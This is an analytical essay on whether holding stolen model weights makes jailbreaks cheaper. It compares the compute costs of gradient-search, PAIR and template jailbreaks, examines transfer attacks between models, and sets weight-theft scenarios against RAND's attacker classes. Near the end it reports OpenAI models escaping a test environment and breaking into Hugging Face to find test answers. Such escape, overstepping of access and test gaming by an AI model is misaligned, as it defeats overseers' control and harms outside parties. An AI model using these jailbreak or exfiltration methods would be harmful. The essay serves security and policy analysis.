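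Their main measure is the average computation spent per request by the time half of the requests have succeeded. Let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the share of requests that succeed within $\lambda$ steps, and $\bar C(\lambda)$ the average computation used up to then. The measure is

$$C_{@0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\{\bar C(\lambda) : \hat R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\}.$$

Suppose each step takes 10 TFLOPs and there are four requests. One succeeds at the first step, another at the second, and two fail. Half have succeeded after two steps, using an average of $(10+20+20+20)/4 = 17.5$ TFLOPs per request. If fewer than half of the requests succeed within ten steps, the researchers record the attack's compute as infinite.

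On the fully trained version of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-weight model based on Meta's Llama 3.1, the results were:

| Attack | Needs the weights | TFLOPs to reach 50% success | Success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Yes | 504 | 54% |
| Iterative refinement (PAIR) | No | 72 | 79% |
| Templates | No | 26 | 90% |

Gradient search used about seven times as much computation as PAIR and 20 times as much as the templates, and it succeeded less often. Figures on the second test set were similar, with gradient search using 494 TFLOPs, PAIR 83 and the templates 27. The templates used the least computation on all nine models.

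Gradient search takes a lot of compute because every step involves many trials. It uses the gradient to list promising changes, runs the model on 128 of them and keeps the best. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the gradient calculation as three more runs. With a 100-token input, one step on an 8-billion-weight model takes about $131 \times 1.6 \approx 210$ TFLOPs before the model has written its answer. In a study that counted only steps, this would count the same as sending a single template.

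The published totals don't quite fit the published method. With the text lengths given in the paper, one template attempt on this model would take about 36 TFLOPs, more than the 26 reported for reaching 50% success. The lengths may be in characters rather than tokens, which would make them about four times too large. The comparison between attacks still holds, because by the same calculation a gradient step takes about seven times as much compute as a template attempt, close to the 6.4 times measured on the version of Tulu 3 without safety training.

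The test also ran gradient search only briefly. Ten steps with 128 candidates each make 1,280 trials, whereas the version that Chao and colleagues compared with PAIR used about 256,000. A longer run would probably succeed on more requests but would use far more computation.

The gap in computation between gradient search and templates grew with model size. Across three related Qwen models, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, the computation needed rose 20-fold for gradient search but only 2.8-fold for templates. Leading models are much larger still. However, none of the models in the study had a separate classifier, and gradient search might be worth the computation against a stolen classifier that blocks nearly every template.

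Gradient search also exploited a weakness that training had left open in one model, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, which had received extra safety training on requests in ordinary language. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% on the original model to 75% on this one, while the rate for gradient search, which can produce strings that no person would write, rose from 36% to 67%. Even so, gradient search needed 189 TFLOPs to reach 50% success, while templates needed 25.

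All these attacks were cheap. On one chip, gradient search took three to ten hours to work through 200 requests, and the other methods took between half an hour and an hour. At $1 an hour, the most expensive run would have cost $10. A thief could also run templates or PAIR on the stolen copy instead of gradient search.

The study therefore gives little reason to think that holding the weights reduces the computation a jailbreak needs. Holding them does let the attacker make as many attempts as their machines allow, without a provider recording the failures. These advantages matter most in a long search, where the provider's bans would cost the attacker far more than the queries.

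### A jailbreak found on another model

Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested an attacker who has the weights of one model but wants to jailbreak another. They used gradient search to find jailbreaks on one open model, then tried them on Qwen3-8B, which they treated as closed. The jailbreaks worked on 15% of requests in the first test set and 6% in the second. The success rate rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so more computation on the first model would probably not have helped much.

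The paper is inconsistent about which model the jailbreaks came from. It describes the experiment as using an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, but its results, tables and figures refer to Qwen2.5-0.5B. The jailbreaks more likely came from Qwen, the smaller model. Dividing the 15% success rate by the reported success per TFLOP gives about 30 TFLOPs per request, which is plausible for a search on Qwen but far too low for one on Tulu 3.

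If the attack was developed on the small model, the 15% came from transferring it to a newer model with 16 times as many weights. A thief with an exact copy of the target should do much better, at least until the provider updates the service. After an update, the copy and the target are different models, though usually much more closely related than the two in this experiment.

Even a 15% success rate could help an attacker who hasn't stolen the weights. If any harmful answer would do, the attacker would need about seven queries to the target per success, or 17 at the 6% rate, so a free open model already provides some of the benefit of a stolen one. An attacker who needed a particular answer couldn't rely on these averages, because a jailbreak that failed once might fail every time it was resent.

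### What a theft would take

The saving has to be weighed against the difficulty of stealing the weights. RAND divided attackers into five classes by their resources, and matched each class with the level of security that should stop it. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use the same classes:

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to | Security level needed |
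|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | 1 |
| Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | 2 |
| Criminal syndicate | 10 | Several months | $1 million | 3 |
| Leading state group, ordinary operation | 100 | A year | $10 million | 4 |
| Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | 5 |

The budgets are what each attacker could spend on one operation, so a theft may cost less. RAND warns that another attack can add little cost for groups that already have the tools. RAND's third class also includes company insiders, who have much less money and skill than a syndicate but may already have access to the weights.

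*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers a thief who has broken into a server and reached the weights but can't carry them out on a storage device. The thief has to send them over the network slowly enough to avoid notice. A terabyte would take about 12 days at one megabyte per second and more than three years at ten kilobytes per second. Compressing the weights would shorten both times. The paper assumes that the thief uses fake accounts on the service, so account controls may matter even to someone stealing the weights to escape them.

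Limits on output may therefore do more to prevent theft than to slow a jailbreak search. RAND's fourth security level includes hardware limits on how fast data can leave. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that limiting output from systems with access to the weights was extremely useful and put little burden on honest customers, while others thought it was ineffective and harmful to normal use.

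**A novice** would gain the most relative to their budget. Under the earlier assumptions, replacing banned accounts at $1 each during a search for a universal jailbreak would cost $33,000, more than the novice that Clymer and colleagues describe could spend. But that novice has no professional knowledge of information security, whereas even RAND's amateur has some. Basic precautions should keep the novice from getting the weights unless a company is careless. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops, though she expected companies to confine them increasingly to data centres.

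A novice is more likely to use weights that somebody else has released or stolen. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip out a model's safeguards and distribute the result widely. RAND counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, involving models from Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public cases of weight theft as of December 2025, but that wouldn't include thefts nobody noticed.

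**A criminal group** could attempt a theft, but accounts might be cheaper. With $33,000 for accounts and the $30,000 of labour assumed earlier, the jailbreak search would cost about $63,000, or 6% of the $1 million in RAND's table. Theft would make sense only if the group expected it to be fairly cheap or wanted the weights for another reason, such as selling them. The group might also be able to bribe an employee. Security varies between companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, and others have made no public commitment.

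**A state** can afford both, so saving on queries hardly matters to it. The same $63,000 is 0.6% of the budget for an ordinary operation by a leading state group. A state has much stronger reasons to steal the weights than avoiding bans. Its staff could ask questions without revealing their plans to a foreign company, and the model would keep working if that company cut off the country's access. The state would also save the cost of training a comparable model. For GPT-4, RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million.

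States also have the best chance of stealing the weights. RAND listed 38 ways to attack a company's weights and judged eight of them probably impossible for anyone below the level of a leading state group. It wrote in 2024 that its highest security level was "currently not possible" to achieve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of a standard for that level, but it doesn't show that any company meets it. Some of RAND's experts thought the third level would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would significantly hinder the most capable states.

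AI may be making theft easier for weaker attackers. RAND's estimates date from 2024, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face by combining stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. The models were looking for test answers rather than a rival's weights, but they did the kind of work that RAND's criminal syndicate would need skilled people to do.

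Those models were set to refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. A novice who wanted similar help from a provider's model would first have to jailbreak it, and would face the queries, flags and bans that stealing the weights was supposed to avoid. They could use an open model instead, if it were good enough at hacking to carry out the theft.
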